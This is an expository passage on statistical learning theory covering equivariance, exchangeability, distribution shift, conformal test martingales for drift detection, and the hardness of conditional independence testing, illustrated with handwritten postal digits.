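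This can't be the whole explanation. A protein's structure doesn't depend on its orientation, yet AlphaFold 3 did well without the built-in symmetry. In the study of photographs, the equivariant network could use orientation in its last step, so orientation probably doesn't explain why it fell behind after training on ImageNet. It also had only a sixth as many parameters as the original, which may have limited what it could learn from a large collection. Its smaller size may also have helped it on the small collections, where large networks overfit more easily. When Hölzl and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much smaller design, the gain fell from 11.84 points to 4.80.

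The results also depend on what the experimenters kept fixed. Augmentation makes up for missing data with extra computation, so it looks good when computation is plentiful and poor when each network gets the same short training. Closing the gap for colliding objects took thousands of passes through the data, while the image networks trained from scratch received only 30 to 300.

The linear model also helps explain why the two scaling results differ. With an exact symmetry, the unrestricted learner's error is *d* times the symmetric learner's, whatever the number of examples. Brehmer and colleagues found a roughly constant ratio when they compared two similar transformers. The widening gap in the force-field study would then need another cause, and the more detailed geometric quantities are the obvious candidate. The comparison is loose, since scaling is measured in examples in one case and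 in computation in the other.

Finally, a network without a built-in symmetry still makes other assumptions about its inputs. The ordinary transformer in the collision experiment was already equivariant to the order in which it received the pieces of each object, and transformers seem well suited to learning rotations. An engineer who replaces an equivariant network with a transformer and augmented data may therefore give up less than it appears, but could give up more with a convolutional network. None of these studies varied the exactness of the symmetry, the amount of data and the amount of computation separately within one design, which would be necessary to decide between the explanations.

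An engineer may still want to assume symmetry even when it lowers a benchmark score. On ModelNet40, the network trained without rotations had the best accuracy, 78.1%, but only because someone had aligned the objects beforehand. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test objects at random, its accuracy fell to 16.9%. The orientations of the molecules in QM9 probably come from the default settings of a commercial program that generated their shapes. A network that has learned to rely on these orientations will work only as long as nobody changes those settings.

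## The assumption that future inputs resemble past ones

A test error measured on QM9's aligned molecules, or on last month's mail, is a guide to future performance only if new inputs resemble the old ones. The usual exact form of this assumption is exchangeability. A sequence of examples *Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z<sub>n</sub>*, each an input with its correct output, is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable:

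$$P(Z_1=z_1,\dots,Z_n=z_n)=P(Z_1=z_{\pi(1)},\dots,Z_n=z_{\pi(n)})$$

for every permutation *π* of the numbers 1 to *n*. The order of the examples then carries no information.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a clerk thoroughly shuffles 60 envelopes for Buffalo and 40 for Albany. The envelopes are exchangeable because every order is equally probable, but they are not independent, because once 60 Buffalo envelopes have gone by, the rest must be for Albany. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that shuffling a finite data set makes it exchangeable but does not turn it into independent draws. The two assumptions are nearly the same for sequences that could continue forever. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, cites Bruno de Finetti's theorem that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if one distribution had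 been picked at random and every example then drawn independently from it.

Researchers often shuffle a data set before dividing it into training and test examples. This makes the two parts exchangeable, even if the data changed steadily during collection. For a post office training a system to read handwriting, the test error is then a fair estimate of the error on more mail from the same collection. But shuffling also removes any trend in the handwriting, which the office could have used to see that the system might do worse next month.

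### A guarantee from ranks

Exchangeability alone supports a strong guarantee about how a new example ranks against old ones. Suppose we score 99 old examples and one new one for strangeness, using any formula that treats all 100 alike. If the examples are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it is the strangest with probability 1/100. This holds for every distribution and every such formula, even one that measures strangeness poorly.

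Conformal methods are built on this fact. The p-value of a new example is roughly the share of examples that are at least as strange. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) uses p-values to flag unusual inputs. A rule that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less has at most a 5% chance of flagging a normal input. P-values can also be used to build sets of possible answers. A digit reader can try each of the ten labels on a new image and keep those with a p-value above 0.05. This set contains the correct digit with a probability of at least 95%. A bad formula for scoring strangeness makes such sets large, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

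Other guarantees, including the bound on empirical risk minimisation and the margin of error around a test result, need the stronger assumption of independent draws. Both assumptions are doubtful for data that arrive over time. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that successive measurements usually depend on one another, so their order carries information.

### What can change

A joint distribution over images *X* and digits *Y* can change by chance or because senders adapt to the machine. Researchers usually distinguish three pure kinds of change.

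| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example from the mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P*(*X*), which images occur | *P*(*Y* given *X*), what each image means | More senders use felt pens |
| Label shift | *P*(*Y*), how common each digit is | *P*(*X* given *Y*), how people write each digit | A bulk customer writes to a postal code full of 7s |
| Concept shift | *P*(*Y* given *X*) | *P*(*X*) | A shape that used to mean a 7 comes to mean a 1 |

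Label shift can change the best reading of an unclear image, even though everyone still writes the digits as before. Suppose that 10% of 1s and 2% of 7s come out as the same ambiguous stroke. If 1s and 7s are equally common, the stroke is a 1 with a probability of 83%. If 7s become ten times as common as 1s, this probability falls to 33%, and the best answer becomes 7. Label shift therefore usually violates the covariate shift assumption, and a correction designed for one kind of shift can be wrong for the other.

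*Testing for concept shift online* (2020) uses a weaker form of exchangeability to tell some of these cases apart, requiring only that examples with the same label be interchangeable. A large increase in the share of 7s breaks ordinary exchangeability but not this weaker form, so a test of the weaker form doesn't detect changes in label frequencies. It would still detect both a switch to felt pens and a new way of writing 1s.

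To see how much damage a shift can do, consider yes-or-no labels and a classifier *ĥ* that makes the fewest mistakes on *n* old examples. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound that goes back to Shai Ben-David and colleagues. With high probability,

$$R_{new}(\hat h)\;\le\;\min_{h\in H} R_{old}(h)+2C\sqrt{\frac{VC(H)}{n}}+E\,|f_{old}(X)-f_{new}(X)|+d_{TV}$$

Here *R* is the error rate, *C* is a constant, *VC*(*H*) is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class *H*, and *f*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* has the label "yes". The last term is the total variation distance, which is the most that the probability of any set of inputs differs between the old and new distributions. If 5% of the new mail is of a kind that never occurred before and the rest follows the old distribution, this term is 0.05. Adding more old examples reduces only the square-root term.

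Total variation also counts changes in the inputs that make no difference to any classifier in the class. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a narrower measure, the discrepancy distance. For yes-or-no labels, it is the largest change, from the old inputs to the new, in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree. Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs, but the term for the relation between input and output, |*f*<sub>old</sub> − *f*<sub>new</sub>|, depends on the new labels.

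### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

New inputs are usually cheap and their labels expensive, so engineers would like to adapt a model using unlabelled inputs alone. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that receives labelled examples from the old distribution and only inputs from the new one. They considered three assumptions:

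- The old and new inputs have similar distributions, as far as classifiers in the class can tell.
- Some classifier in the class has a low error on both.
- Covariate shift holds, so each input's label has the same probabilities in both.

Learning is possible when training and future inputs are similar and a single classifier works well on both. The covariate shift assumption, which most work on adaptation relies on, cannot replace either condition.

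A version of their example uses 2,000 numbered points on a line. The old distribution is spread evenly over the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new one over the even-numbered points. The learner chooses a threshold and answers 1 below it and 0 above it. On any stretch of the line, the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one, so the two distributions differ there by at most 0.1 percentage points. Covariate shift holds automatically, because no point occurs in both distributions. The even-numbered points could all be 0s or all be 1s, and the learner receives the same data in either case, however much it collects. Whatever classifier it returns, its error rates on the new distribution in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

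A smoothness assumption would rule out this example, which may seem contrived because it allows close neighbours to have opposite labels. That assumption would help the learner, but it is about the function and does not come from the new inputs. Assuming covariate shift alone rules out little when inputs hardly ever repeat. Two envelopes almost never produce the same 256 grey values, so almost any labelling of next month's images is consistent with last month's.

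Ben-David and colleagues also examined reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to old examples resembling the new inputs. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere. A classifier that predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it does best with a threshold of 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9. If all the new inputs lie above 0.9 and their label is still 1, the original classifier gets them all wrong, while reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and gets them all right. If their label has become 0, the results are reversed. The learner cannot tell these cases apart. Reweighting fails in the second case because the relation between inputs and labels changed, but interleaving old and new points, as in the earlier example, produces the same dilemma even when covariate shift holds.

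Another remedy is to train a network whose internal representations have the same distribution for old and new inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the distributions match and the error on old data is low, but the network still fails on new data. This could happen if 1s and 7s were equally common in both collections and the network represented new 7s exactly as it represents old 1s, and new 1s as it represents old 7s. It would then misread every new digit even though the distributions matched perfectly.

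Unlabelled inputs can still help a learner that makes strong enough assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings where most of the required sample can be unlabelled new inputs, with only a modest number of labelled old examples. The total sample size required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Betting against exchangeability

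A monitor could warn the office that the mail has changed, even if nobody can guarantee a repair. A single small p-value means little, since one normal digit in twenty has a p-value below 0.05. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the office repeated its test of refusal rates every month at the 5% level, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the mail hadn't changed.

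A conformal test martingale avoids this by treating the evidence as the stake of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against exchangeability. For every new example, the monitor does the following:

1. Score the example for strangeness relative to the examples so far.
2. Turn the score into a p-value.
3. Multiply the stake by *f*(*p*), where *f* is a betting function chosen before the p-value is known.
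4. Raise the alarm if the stake has reached 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm.

Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, applies the method to handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, in the same 16 by 16 format as those of Le Cun and colleagues. His score is the distance to the nearest digit with the same label divided by the distance to the nearest digit with a different label. A digit labelled 3 that lies 6 units from the nearest other 3 and 4 units from the nearest 8 scores 1.5, which is strange. If *α<sub>i</sub>* is the score of the *i*-th example, the p-value of the *n*-th is

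$$p_n=\frac{|\{i:\alpha_i>\alpha_n\}|+\theta_n\,|\{i:\alpha_i=\alpha_n\}|}{n}$$

where *θ<sub>n</sub>* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If only one of 200 digits is stranger than the newest and no others tie with it, its p-value lies between 0.005 and 0.01. Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

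A betting function is fair if its average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. One that pays out on strange examples is

$$f(p)=0.5\,p^{-0.5}$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so three in a row turn a stake of 1 into 125, above the threshold of 100 for a 1% false-alarm rate. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the stake unchanged, and a higher one reduces it by at most half.

The false-alarm rate follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If *S<sub>n</sub>* is the stake after *n* examples and the examples are exchangeable, then for every *C* of at least 1,

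$$P(S_n\ge C\ \text{for some } n)\le \frac{1}{C}$$

To see why, imagine many gamblers who each start with 1 and stop on reaching 100. Fair bets keep their average wealth at 1. If more than 1% of them reached 100, those gamblers alone would bring the average above 1. The inequality holds for as long as the monitor runs, so the office can check the stake after every digit without raising the false-alarm rate.

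On the postal digits in their original order, Vovk's martingale reached a huge final value. A conventional test of the same scores, run once on the whole collection, gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. Even this standard collection of digits is therefore not exchangeable. The martingale is more useful than the conventional test because it can raise an alarm while the data are still arriving, in time for the office to retrain its reader. Vovk reports that a Microsoft Azure service for detecting anomalies in time series has used the method.

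The test is valid whatever score and betting strategy it uses, but its power to detect a change depends on both. Hallberg Szabadváry discusses a popular martingale, the Simple Jumper, that bets only on whether p-values are high or low on average. It may miss a change that makes some digits stranger and others more ordinary, because the p-values then cluster near both 0 and 1. *Betting on Moments* replaces the Simple Jumper's linear bets with polynomials that can detect such patterns.

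### Shifts that come late

The longer the gambler bets before a change occurs, the more evidence it usually takes to detect it. While nothing has changed, the bet 0.5*p*<sup>−0.5</sup> typically shrinks the stake by about 18% per example. After 100 ordinary examples, the stake is around four billionths, and raising it to 100 takes 15 p-values of 0.01, compared with three from the starting stake of 1. After 4,000 ordinary examples, it takes about 480 such p-values.

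Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address this by dividing the initial stake among many gamblers who start at different times. Each holds cash until its turn, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. If the shift comes after *t* ordinary examples, that gambler's share is roughly 1/*t* of the initial stake. For *t* = 4,000, about eight p-values of 0.01 would then be enough to raise the alarm, or slightly more once smaller terms are included. Liu and colleagues prove that any method with the same lifelong control of false alarms has a delay that grows with the logarithm of *t*. In experiments with shifts after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary examples, their monitor raised the alarm two to five times faster than earlier ones.

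Examples from after the shift also make the p-values less sensitive to it. The standard method compares each example with all earlier ones, so as post-shift examples gradually join the comparison pool, the new handwriting starts to look normal. Shaer and colleagues had earlier proposed comparing only with a fixed reference set from before deployment. A finite reference set only approximates the old distribution, so the monitor must subtract a penalty from the gambler's winnings to keep the bets fair. With 1,000 reference examples, a standard confidence band extends 4.3 percentage points on each side, and the monitor may miss shifts smaller than that.

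### A drastic change that leaves every p-value uniform

Exchangeable data produce uniform p-values, but non-exchangeable data can too. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a change that no conformal test martingale using a particular score can detect.

Each example is a pair of numbers, *X* and *Y*, that follow a bell-shaped distribution in which both have variance 1 and their covariance is 1/2. Both means are 0 for the first 10,000 examples, then jump to new values for the next 10,000. A forecaster who knows the true distribution from before the jump predicts *Y* from *X*. She scores each example by how probable its *Y* is given its *X*, which is the best possible score for making predictions.

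When the means jumped to (2, 2), the martingale ended above 10<sup>255</sup>. When they jumped to (20, 10), a much larger change that moved the points into a separate cloud, the p-values stayed uniform and the martingale declined, just as they would have if the means had not changed.

Before the change, the best prediction of *Y* is *X*/2. After the jump to (20, 10), it is 10 + (*X* − 20)/2 = *X*/2, the same as before. The inputs have moved, but the relation between input and output and the sizes of the prediction errors have not changed. The score depends only on that relation. After the jump to (2, 2), the best prediction becomes *X*/2 + 1, so for every *X* the old prediction is too low by 1 on average.

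This blind spot did not harm the forecaster, because her prediction intervals remained valid and just as narrow. Uniform p-values preserve the conformal guarantee for intervals based on the same score, but that guarantee covers only how often an interval contains the right answer. Suppose a monitor scores examples by the size of the prediction error and ignores its sign. If forecasts of a river's height go from 10 centimetres too high to 10 centimetres too low, the scores do not change, even though low forecasts are worse for the people behind the dyke. Hallberg Szabadváry also warns that an attacker who knows the score and the original distribution might design a change that the monitor cannot detect.

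One remedy is to use more than one score. Adding a measure of how far an example lies from the old mean makes the jump to (20, 10) detectable. Running a separate martingale for each score also works, but a standard correction for multiple tests raises the threshold. With five scores and an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, each martingale has to reach 500. The best score for detection compares an example's probability before and after the change, which requires knowing the change in advance. Nobody has established when flexible models such as neural networks have such blind spots, though exact ones may be rare.

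### Models that adapt while in use

A model that keeps learning after deployment could cope with some shifts by itself, but it also changes the scores that a monitor depends on. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied this with three pretrained forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on five public series covering weather, electricity and road traffic. Each model forecasts the next 96 steps. An added adapter corrects the forecasts and learns from their errors. A conformal test martingale monitors the same errors and triggers protective action when its stake reaches 20, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%.

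The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs on data the researchers had not tampered with. Its design differed from the textbook version in some details, but a textbook martingale also crossed the threshold in all 180 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, it would have crossed in at most 9 of them on average. Real weather and traffic do change, so these counts alone do not show that the alarms were false. Han and colleagues therefore simulated data in which nothing changed, with 60 runs of 20,000 steps for each condition.

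One cause was the overlap between successive forecasts. A forecast of the next 96 steps shares 95 of them with the forecast made one step later, so an unusual hour affects 96 successive scores. Scores *k* steps apart have a correlation of (96 − *k*)/96, so neighbouring scores are more alike than distant ones, which violates exchangeability. The simulation could either give each forecast fresh random noise or let successive forecasts share it.

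| Forecaster | Noise in successive targets | Runs in which the textbook martingale crossed 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Already correct | Fresh | 2 or 3 of 60 |
| Already correct | Shared | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| Still learning | Fresh | 1 or 2 of 60 |
| Still learning | Shared | 54 or 55 of 60 |

Learning can also cause false alarms. In another simulation without drift, the adapter started with a poor estimate of the noise in the data. As the estimate improved, the typical score rose from 90.2 to 96.1, so each new score exceeded most of the earlier ones and the martingale rose as it would after a real change. All eleven variants that learned the noise level this way raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs, compared with 1 to 3 of 60 for the eight that kept it fixed. Fixing the noise level did not stop the alarms on the real series. The martingale also crossed the threshold in 45 of 45 runs when it was applied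 to the errors of the original models, with no adapter, so on most of the series the errors were already dependent before any adaptation.

Adaptation can also hide a real change. Within 96 steps of a lasting change, the adapter's errors looked normal, while the unadapted model's errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level. A different type of detector detected the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the unadapted model, and in none when it monitored the adapter. On four of the five series, the adapter's error after a change was well below the unadapted model's, so the alarm was missing partly because the adapter was working. On the weather series, the adapter's error was 2 to 323 times the unadapted model's, and an alarm would have been useful.

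Responding to an alarm could do more harm than the change itself. Each alarm partly reset the adapter's memory and made it learn faster. After one brief disturbance in the weather series, this made two of the three models' adapted forecasts diverge in every run. The third finished with a squared error of 2.57 to 3.06, compared with 0.36 without the monitor. Across all conditions, 60 of 450 runs diverged, and removing the reset cut this to 1. These runs gave the adapter each outcome immediately, which is impossible for a 96-step forecast. With a realistic delay, only 2 of 450 runs diverged.

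Han and colleagues tested several remedies:

- Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. This restores the guarantee for a forecaster that is already correct, but not for one that is learning. On the real series, it reduced the runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11.
- Monitoring an unadapted copy of the model keeps lasting changes visible.
- Limiting each response to an alarm, by leaving out the reset and preventing new alarms from prolonging the recovery period, prevented most of the divergence.

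None of these restored a proven false-alarm rate for the full system. With realistic feedback, the adapter did worse than the unadapted model in 29 of 30 comparisons. This may be a weakness of that adapter, because another improved the forecasts on every series except weather. The pretrained models may have seen some of these public series before, which makes their forecasts hard to judge.

### Detecting a harmful shift

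An alarm from a martingale is evidence that the examples are not exchangeable, but not that the model has become worse. For example, if people start writing more neatly, p-values become larger, and a martingale that bets on large p-values will raise an alarm even though the change is an improvement.

A monitor can instead bet directly on the error rate. Suppose the sorting office tolerates a 5% error rate and clerks check randomly chosen digits. The monitor multiplies its stake by 0.8 when the machine was right and by 4.8 when it was wrong. If the error rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 4.8 = 1, and if it is lower, the average is below 1. Ville's inequality then limits false alarms as before, and the inputs may change in any way as long as the chance of an error stays at or below 5%. If the error rate rises to 20%, the stake reaches 100 after about 34 checked digits. If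 it rises only to 10%, the stake shrinks and the alarm will probably never go off. With smaller bets, using factors of 0.95 and 1.95, the monitor would detect that rise after about 220 digits.

In 2022, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas published tests that track a deployed model's error. Han and colleagues also mention a method that limits the running error using few true labels, one that adjusts for covariate shift, and one that uses a second model instead of labels to estimate the first model's errors. The second model is also learned, so it needs its own assumption about new inputs. By Ben-David and colleagues' argument, unlabelled inputs cannot show whether that assumption still holds.

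Monitoring inputs can warn of a problem sooner than monitoring accuracy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging scanner. The correct diagnoses arrive late or not at all, so a drop in accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time, but the new images are available immediately. If the monitor raises an alarm about the images, the hospital could have doctors check a random sample of the model's latest readings and use the error rate in that sample to decide whether to stop using the model.

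The sample has to be random. If the Postal Service checked only the addresses that its machines reject, it would miss the digits that the machines misread with high confidence.

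## Assumptions that data cannot test, and learners that check what they need

Under the covariate shift assumption, an image means the same digit whichever month it arrives in. Unlabelled images cannot confirm this, but an office could pay clerks to label images from both months and compare the results. If images never repeat, even these labels are not enough, because a test that limits false alarms whatever the mail looks like cannot detect a violation better than chance.

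### Where conditional independence comes in

The covariate shift assumption is an example of conditional independence. Two quantities *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent given a third, *Z*, if *X* tells nothing more about *Y* once *Z* is known. In terms of probabilities,

$$p(x,y\mid z)=p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)$$

for every *z* that can occur. For covariate shift, *X* is the month, *Y* is the digit and *Z* is the image.

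Causal discovery methods depend on such claims. Suppose thick strokes and 7s occur together in Buffalo only because the business customer with the felt pen writes most of the 7s. Once the sender is known, stroke thickness gives no further information about the digit. These methods search data for this pattern and, where they find it, infer that neither quantity directly influences the other.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) also mentions invariant prediction, which uses data from several environments, such as several post offices. For each set of features, it tests whether knowing the environment still helps predict the label once those features are known. Stroke thickness should fail this test, since it predicts 7s only in Buffalo, while the shape of the digit should pass.

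Both methods count a failure to reject the null hypothesis as a positive result. A test with little power could therefore lead them to wrongly accept stroke thickness as a feature that means the same thing everywhere.

### A test that is always valid detects nothing

Independence between two quantities is easy to test when we don't condition on a third. To test whether thickness is related to the digit, we can shuffle the thickness values among the images many times and compute the correlation after each shuffle. If the two are independent, every shuffle is as probable as the real order, so the real correlation ranks in the top 5% at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. If we condition on a third quantity *Z* that takes only a few values, such as a handful of senders, we can shuffle within each sender's envelopes. But if every value of *Z* occurs only once, each group contains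 a single envelope, so we can't shuffle within groups.

Shah and Peters proved that no cleverer method gets around this. Let *Z* be continuous, and take any test that rejects with a probability of at most *α* for every continuous distribution in which *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent. Then for every continuous distribution *Q* in which they are dependent,

$$P_Q(\text{the test rejects})\le\alpha$$

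At a level of 5%, the test does no better than one that ignores the data and rejects at random one time in twenty.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof of a closely related result. Take a dependent distribution *Q* and a test that uses *n* examples:

1. Draw a huge pool of *N* examples from *Q*. Because *Z* is continuous, no two of them have the same *Z*.
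2. Treat the pool as a distribution in its own right, in which each example has probability 1/*N*. Here *Z* identifies the example and so determines both *X* and *Y*. Nothing remains for *X* to tell about *Y*, so conditional independence holds trivially.
3. Draw *n* examples from the pool, putting each one back. Since the test is valid, it rejects with a probability of at most *α*.
4. Unless some example comes up twice, these draws look exactly like *n* fresh draws from *Q*. The probability of a repeat is at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2*N*.

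The test's power against *Q* is therefore at most *α* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2*N*. For 1,000 examples and a pool of a billion, the second term is about 0.0005, so a test at the 5% level has power of at most 5.05%. We can bring this bound arbitrarily close to 5% by making the pool larger.

Shah and Peters's theorem requires a continuous distribution, which the pool is not. Spreading each example evenly over a box small enough that no two boxes share a value of *Z* makes the distribution continuous. *Z* then still identifies the box, and *X* and *Y* vary independently within each box.

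Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions on a bounded region are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every conditionally independent one, so the theorem does not imply that every dependent distribution closely resembles some independent one. The pool is also very different from *Q*, but detecting the difference would take far more than *n* examples.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example in which the relevant information in *Z* is hard to detect. Let *Z* be a random number, and let *X* and *Y* each be the thirtieth decimal digit of *Z* plus separate noise of variance 1. The correlation between *X* and *Y* is about 0.89, and *Z* seems unrelated to either. Yet *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent given *Z*, because the digit they share is part of *Z*. Ordinary computer arithmetic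 keeps about 16 significant digits, so the data file would not contain the digit that explains the correlation.

### False alarms on ordinary data

He et al. doubt that hidden digits explain why popular tests so often fail in practice. The tests usually fail by detecting a dependence that does not exist, and He et al. attribute these false alarms to errors in prediction.

The generalised covariance measure, the test that Shah and Peters propose, shows how this happens. It predicts *X* from *Z* and *Y* from *Z*, multiplies the two prediction errors for each data point, and averages the products. If *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent given *Z* and the predictions are good, the average should be close to zero.

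Suppose both predictions miss the same pattern in *Z*, with a typical size of 0.2, and the noise in each quantity has variance 1. The leftovers then have a covariance of 0.04, although *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent. With 100 examples, this is too small to matter. With 10,000, the standardised average is typically about 3.8, and the test rejects beyond 1.96 at the 5% level. More data therefore make a false alarm more likely unless the predictions also improve. Shah and Peters's guarantee requires the product of the two mean squared prediction errors to shrink faster than 1/*n*. Here the product is 0.0016, while 1/*n* is 0.0001 with 10,000 examples.

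This test can also miss real dependence. If *X* and *Y* rise together for half the values of *Z* and move in opposite directions for the other half, the products cancel. A later version gives different weights to different values of *Z*. The kernel-based test that He and colleagues study does something similar, using a function that measures how alike two values of *Z* are. They show that the choice of this function strongly affects power, which earlier work had overlooked. Their method for choosing it increased power but could also make the false alarms worse.

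He and colleagues also prove that, given the exact conditional averages, a version of the kernel test would be valid for any number of examples and would eventually detect every dependence. The whole difficulty for this kind of test is therefore learning how *X* and *Y* depend on *Z*, which requires an assumption, as any prediction problem does.

### A weaker promise about false alarms

Most tests in use have only pointwise level, which is a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. It means that for each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to *α* or below as data accumulate, but the number of examples needed may have no upper bound across distributions.

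Weakening the guarantee in this way makes some other tests possible. If the variance is finite, the textbook *t*-test of whether an average is zero has pointwise level and detects any nonzero average given enough data, although no test with a uniform guarantee can do the same. Two papers, from 2011 and 2012, claimed similar results for conditional independence, but their proofs were wrong.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that no conditional independence test with pointwise level *α* eventually detects every dependence. For any such test, and any margin however small, there is a dependent distribution that the test detects with a long-run probability of at most *α* plus that margin.

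The "not quite" in the title refers to a positive result. Sutherland constructs a measure of dependence Δ that is zero exactly when conditional independence holds, and a way to estimate it that works for every distribution in the long run. A test can then reject with a probability that approaches

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\min\{1,\Delta/\delta\}$$

where *δ* is a threshold that the user chooses. With *α* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.1, a dependence of 0.02 leads to rejection 24% of the time, and one of 0.1 or more always does in the long run. Lowering the threshold as data accumulate would catch every dependence eventually, but then for some independent distribution the false-alarm rate would keep returning close to 100%.

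This differs from Shah and Peters's theorem, under which power never exceeds *α*. The difference is little help to someone with 10,000 envelopes, because a pointwise guarantee doesn't establish whether 10,000 is enough.

### Assumptions that restore power

Tests regain power if we require them to control false alarms for fewer distributions. One way is to assume that values of *Z* repeat, as senders do. Digital images are technically discrete too, but they almost never repeat, so a test that shuffles within groups of identical images would never reject the null hypothesis.

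Another way is to know how *X* depends on *Z*. Suppose an office tosses a coin for each envelope to decide which of two machines reads it, and wants to know whether the choice of machine affects the envelope's delivery time. The analyst can simulate the coin tosses many times and compare the real result with the simulated ones. The test is exact because the office created the randomness itself. When researchers only estimate the distribution of *X* given *Z*, the guarantee depends on the estimate.

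The most common assumption is smoothness, which means that similar values of *Z* come with similar distributions of *X* and *Y*. We can then shuffle among examples whose *Z* is nearly the same. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study groups chosen after looking at *Z*, including groups of only two. When *Z* is a single number, we sort the examples by *Z*, pair up neighbours, and count the pairs in which the larger *X* goes with the larger *Y*. If *X* and *Y* are conditionally independent and the neighbours are close enough, the count for 1,000 examples behaves like the number of heads in 500 tosses, and 269 or more would occur just under 5% of the time. Chen, Hore and Barber prove that using pairs loses at most a constant amount of power when the distributions are smooth.

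Smoothness cannot be confirmed from the same data. In the pool, *X* and *Y* jump erratically as *Z* changes, yet *n* draws from it look like draws from a smooth dependent distribution. If the 500 bets go too well, either *X* and *Y* are dependent or smoothness is false, and we can tell which only from knowledge of the subject. Smoothness is easy to believe for stroke thickness and writing speed, but not when *Z* is a password or a serial number.

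### Testing what the learner needs

The same pool argument shows that many other assumptions cannot be tested directly. Suppose a learning method works only if its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many features. A pool of a billion Gaussian draws is as far from Gaussian as total variation allows, but 1,000 draws from it look just like 1,000 draws from the Gaussian itself. So no finite number of examples can establish that an unknown distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation. Even with *d* yes-or-no features, testing whether all combinations are equally likely takes about 2<sup>*d*/2</sup> examples, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> for a black-and-white grid of 256 pixels.

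A learner trained on draws from the pool would still do well, because the difference between the pool and the Gaussian is too fine to affect it. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), by Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan, builds on this by letting the learner check only what its guarantee depends on.

In the version given by Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, a testable learner for a hypothesis class *F* either returns a hypothesis *h* or refuses. With high probability, two things must hold:

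- Whenever it returns a hypothesis, whatever the distribution *D* of the examples,

$$L_D(h)\le \min_{f\in F}L_D(f)+\varepsilon$$

- If the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, it does not refuse.

The learner may accept inputs that violate the assumption, as long as its answer is good, so acceptance is not evidence that the inputs are Gaussian. It may also refuse inputs even when learning would have succeeded.

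This guarantee limits how much better any other function in the class could do, which a held-out test cannot. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of held-out examples. The labels may be so noisy that no function in the class could do better, or the learner may have failed to find a function with an error of 5%. The held-out error is the same in both cases. If the classifier came from a testable learner with *ε* = 0.01, the guarantee implies that the best function in the class has an error of at least about 19%.

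### Half-spaces under a Gaussian assumption

A half-space is a classifier that adds up weighted features and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its flat boundary divides the input space in two. Each unit of a neural network would be a half-space if it output only 0 or 1.

Empirical risk minimisation would learn half-spaces well if someone could find the one with the fewest mistakes. For noisy labels and arbitrary inputs, that search is computationally intractable. For Gaussian inputs there is a method that avoids it, which is to fit a polynomial to the labels. Bun and colleagues describe how testable learners combine this method with a check on moments, the averages of products of features, such as the average of *x*<sub>1</sub>²*x*<sub>2</sub>:

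1. Estimate every moment up to some degree *k* and compare it with the Gaussian's. Refuse if any is too far off.
2. Find the polynomial *p* of degree *k* with the smallest average distance |*p*(*x*) − *y*| from the labels.
3. Answer 1 wherever *p*(*x*) exceeds a cut-off between 0 and 1, choosing the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes.

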